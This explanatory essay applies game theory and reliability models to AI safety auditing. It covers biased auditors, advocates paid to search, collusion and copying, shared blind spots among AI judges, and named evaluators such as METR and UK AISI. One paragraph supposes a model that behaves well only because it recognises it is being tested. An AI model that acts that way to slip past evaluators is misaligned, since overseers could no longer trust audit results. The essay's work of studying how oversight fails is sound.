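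Suppose a strict auditor wants public trust to be 0.12 below a system's true safety, and a lenient one wants it to be 0.12 above. The strict auditor reports first, and the lenient one replies. Readers believe the reply only if the lenient auditor would have gained nothing by giving it if the strict auditor's figure were right.

1. The system's safety is 0.50, but the strict auditor reports 0.40. If 0.40 were right, the lenient auditor would gain from any reply between 0.40 and 0.64, so readers ignore replies in that range. They believe a reply of 0.64 or more.
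2. The lenient auditor knows that safety is 0.50 and wants a trust level of 0.62. It replies 0.64, and readers believe it. The strict auditor's understatement has raised trust instead of lowering it.
3. If the strict auditor reports 0.50, the lenient auditor could gain only from replies between 0.50 and 0.74, which readers ignore. Trust is then 0.50, so the strict auditor does best by telling the truth.

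This threat fails near the top of the scale, because if the strict auditor reports more than 0.76, a believable correction would have to be above 1. Readers can therefore learn the exact safety of any system below 0.76, but only that the others are above it. Still, the two opinions remove about 99% of the variance, compared with 58% for either auditor alone. If the lenient auditor reports first, the gap moves to the bottom of the scale, where the most dangerous systems are. A public that fears a catastrophe should therefore have the strict auditor report first and the lenient one reply. Krishna and Morgan also showed that a longer debate, in which the experts can rebut each other, may reveal everything.

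The example assumes that both auditors measure safety exactly and that readers know both biases. With imperfect measurements, readers can't tell an honest disagreement from an exaggeration. Thordal-Le Quement's *The (Human) Sampler's Curses* models hidden biases. A decision-maker pays to consult experts one at a time without knowing which are biased. Biased experts imitate unbiased ones to discourage further questions, and each expert reveals less when the decision-maker consults more widely. The decision-maker can therefore be worse off when more experts are available or when consulting them costs less.

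### Two auditors and two risks

Battaglini (2002) proved in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that when a question has several dimensions, two experts can generally reveal everything they know, however large their biases. This holds even if two auditors lean the same way on every risk.

Suppose auditor A wants trust to be 0.2 too high on cyber risk and 0.1 too high on biological risk, while auditor B wants it to be 0.1 too high on cyber risk and 0.2 too high on biological risk. The system's cyber safety is 0.5 and its biological safety is 0.4.

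1. A reports cyber safety plus twice the biological safety, which is 1.3. B reports twice the cyber safety plus the biological safety, which is 1.4. Neither sees the other's report.
2. The public solves the two equations and gets the true values, 0.5 and 0.4.
3. If A reports 1.6 instead, the solution becomes 0.4 for cyber and 0.6 for biology. A wanted 0.7 and 0.5. Its loss, measured by squared errors, has doubled from 0.05 to 0.10.

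B's report links the two estimates, so A can raise one only by lowering the other. A's report constrains B in the same way. Battaglini's working paper shows that, when losses are squared errors and reports are simultaneous, it is sufficient for the two biases to point in different directions. The method would fail if B wanted twice as much extra trust as A on both risks, because the biases would then point in the same direction.

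The result may also fail when safety has a lowest and a highest possible value. If cyber safety is 0.05 and biological safety is 0.9, the same exaggeration by A gives estimates of −0.05 and 1.1, which are impossible. Readers then know that an auditor lied but not which one, and whether lying benefits an auditor depends on what readers then believe. *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria* credits this objection to Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi.

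Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested a simple version in the laboratory, with two senders and two questions, each with two possible answers. Receivers got more information from two senders than from one, though how much depended partly on whether each sender shared the receiver's interests on one of the questions. Real auditors are unlikely to report weighted sums, but a regulator could apply the same idea by asking each auditor about the risk on which it has least to gain. For example, a firm that sells cyber defences could report on biological risk.

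### Paying advocates to search

Auditors also have to find evidence before they can report it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that paying two people to search for evidence on opposite sides of a case can be cheaper than paying one person to search for both.

Suppose a regulator will allow a limited release unless it sees evidence. Evidence of safety leads to a full release and evidence of danger to a ban, but if both kinds turn up, they cancel out and the limited release stands. Each search costs $100,000 and succeeds 30% of the time. The regulator can't observe the auditors' effort, so it pays them according to its decision.

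A single auditor who is rewarded for any change to the default has a 30% chance of earning the reward after one search and a 42% chance after two. The second search adds only 12 percentage points because its finding may cancel the first one. The reward must be at least $833,000 to make the auditor do both searches, so the regulator expects to pay $350,000. If searches succeeded half the time or more, no reward would be large enough. Two advocates, each paid only if the decision goes its way, each have a 21% chance of being paid. A reward of $476,000 is enough to make each of them search, and the regulator expects to pay $200,000 in total for the same two searches.

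Advocates hide evidence that helps the other side, so someone else has to make the decision. Their pay also depends on the outcome, which the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators forbid. A regulator could avoid conflicting with those conditions by treating advocates as witnesses rather than auditors. Organizations with strong convictions may need no reward, since a group that believes AI is dangerous will look for dangers anyway.

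### Collusion, copying and a confused public

These arguments all depend on the auditors having different aims. Two auditors that disagree about AI can still share an interest in being invited back by the same developer. Each could avoid challenging the other's weakest claims, and readers would mistake the lack of objections for agreement.

An auditor that reports second may also copy the first, to save work or to avoid looking incompetent. If two neutral auditors independently pass a system, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.5%. If the second auditor copies half the time, the chance is 1.4%, and if it always copies, the chance is 2.3%, the same as after one audit. Keeping the auditors apart would prevent copying but also lose the benefit of their replies to each other. The auditors could instead submit their findings to a third party before seeing each other's, and then publish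 their replies.

Advocates are most useful to a judge who can follow the evidence. Shapiro (2014), in *Special Interests and the Media*, models a journalist who reports expert opinion to a voter while two rival interests invest in credentialed advocates. He applies the model to climate change. A reader who can't tell advocates from independent experts may see one quotation from each side and think experts are evenly divided, even if almost all independent experts agree. A regulator with technical staff could test the competing claims, but most people who read about an AI audit can't.

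### Auditors that miss the same faults

Auditors often make the same errors because they share tests, staff, funders or data from the developer. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, analyse this with a "common-shock" model from reliability engineering. With probability γ, a shared weakness makes every auditor miss a fault. Otherwise, each auditor misses it independently with probability q. The chance that k auditors all miss the fault is:

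γ + (1 − γ) × q^k

Adding auditors shrinks the second term but not the first. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the model to a study of nine AI judges from seven model families, which together were equivalent to only about two independent judges. If each judge misses 10% of faults, a panel of any size could still miss up to 4.6%. Two independent reviewers would together miss only 1%.

The 4.6% is an upper limit. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that a different model fits the same data but implies that only 0.94% of faults would escape all nine judges, and that this share would keep falling as the panel grew. The judges were rating text, not auditing AI systems, so the figure shows how serious shared errors could be but not how common they are in audits.

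Shared errors matter most when readers rely on unanimity. If three neutral auditors with independent errors all pass a system, the chance that it is dangerous is 0.1%. If each auditor still misses 20 of the 100 dangerous systems, but 10 of those 20 are the same for every auditor, the chance rises to 1.3%, too high for a public that accepts 1%. With five auditors it rises slightly further, to 1.4%, because the same 10 dangerous systems still pass while more safe ones fail by mistake.

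People with nothing obvious in common can still make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than independent errors would have produced. Some problems are hard for everyone, so hiring auditors from unconnected organizations doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

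#### AI tools as auditors

An auditor that uses an AI model to examine another model from the same family may miss the same faults the audited model misses. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, an outside firm that does this finds and reports, in the worst case, 8.9% of the faults the audited system missed. The developer's own audit team reaches 51.6% if it uses different technology and tamper-evident records, because it finds far more faults, although it is less willing to report them.

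Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the values behind these percentages instead of measuring them. Under another reading of their assumptions, the internal team's figure falls to 30.6%. They also leave out faults that human auditors find for themselves. The comparison is still a useful warning to readers who check an auditor's ownership but not which model did the testing.

Auditors can also share a testing tool such as Petri, which Anthropic created and Meridian Labs now develops. In Petri, one AI model probes the system being tested in simulated scenarios and another scores the transcripts. According to Useful Machines, version 3.0 separates the probing model from the target so that researchers can change either one. If several auditors used the same scoring model, they would all miss whatever it misses, so each should choose a different one.

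### A firm, a nonprofit and a government institute

Anthropic already works with all three kinds of evaluator. Reuters reports that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will cover model evaluations and adversarial testing. METR relies on donations. The British and American governments' AI institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, also test Anthropic's systems.

| Evaluator | Reasons to be lenient | Reasons to be strict |
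|---|---|---|
| Faculty | Accenture's business with Claude; hope of more work | Fear of being linked to a failure |
| METR | Need for continued access | Convictions of staff and donors |
| Government institutes | Support for domestic industry; need for continued access | Security mission; blame for an accident |

The biases of Faculty and METR probably offset each other best. Faculty has a commercial stake in Claude through Accenture, which plans to certify 50,000 staff on it, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches 4 Role-Based Certifications And Partners With Pearson On Verified Assessment*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include having no financial or operational dependence on the company, which is hard to reconcile with that stake. METR has no such stake, and the convictions of its staff and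 donors may bias it in the opposite direction. The direction of the government institutes' bias is harder to predict.

Averaging several audits can cancel out opposing biases, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the evaluators share. Suppose that Faculty overstates safety by 0.12 because of Accenture's business, METR understates it by 0.12 because of its convictions, and a third evaluator has neither bias. If the need for access also leads all three to add 0.04, their errors are +0.16, −0.08 and +0.04, and the average is 0.04 too high. Adding more evaluators with the same need for access wouldn't reduce that error.

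The three evaluators may also have the same blind spots. Even METR can't normally see the architecture of Anthropic's models, so evaluators with less access probably can't either. Anthropic also supplies much of the data. Its *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford chose their own questions about how people use Claude, but all three studied Anthropic's data through Anthropic's tool. If the tool left out or misclassified a kind of misuse, all three would miss it.

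Several evaluators may still provide only one opinion on a given risk. METR's *Updates* lists reviews of the chapters on misalignment and automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, while SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Each chapter therefore gets one specialist's opinion, and a danger that Anthropic left out of its report may get none. *Updates* also lists a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring system by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. They found new vulnerabilities, but their joint work counts as only one audit.

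When evaluators do examine the same risk, they may miss the same faults. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that UK AISI and Apollo Research both tested an early snapshot of a model for misalignment. Both would have missed a fault that appeared only in the final version. Both also looked for signs that the model recognized tests, and UK AISI varied key features of the test environment to check its results. If, despite these checks, the model had behaved well only because it knew it was being tested, the second evaluation would have added little to the first.

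Government institutes may be best placed to find problems that the other auditors miss. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits governments with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. An institute could use that expertise to choose which threats to test for, instead of starting from the developer's list. It could also test the final version of the model and use another company's AI to read the transcripts. Its errors would then be less likely to match those of Faculty and METR, even if it were no less biased than they are.
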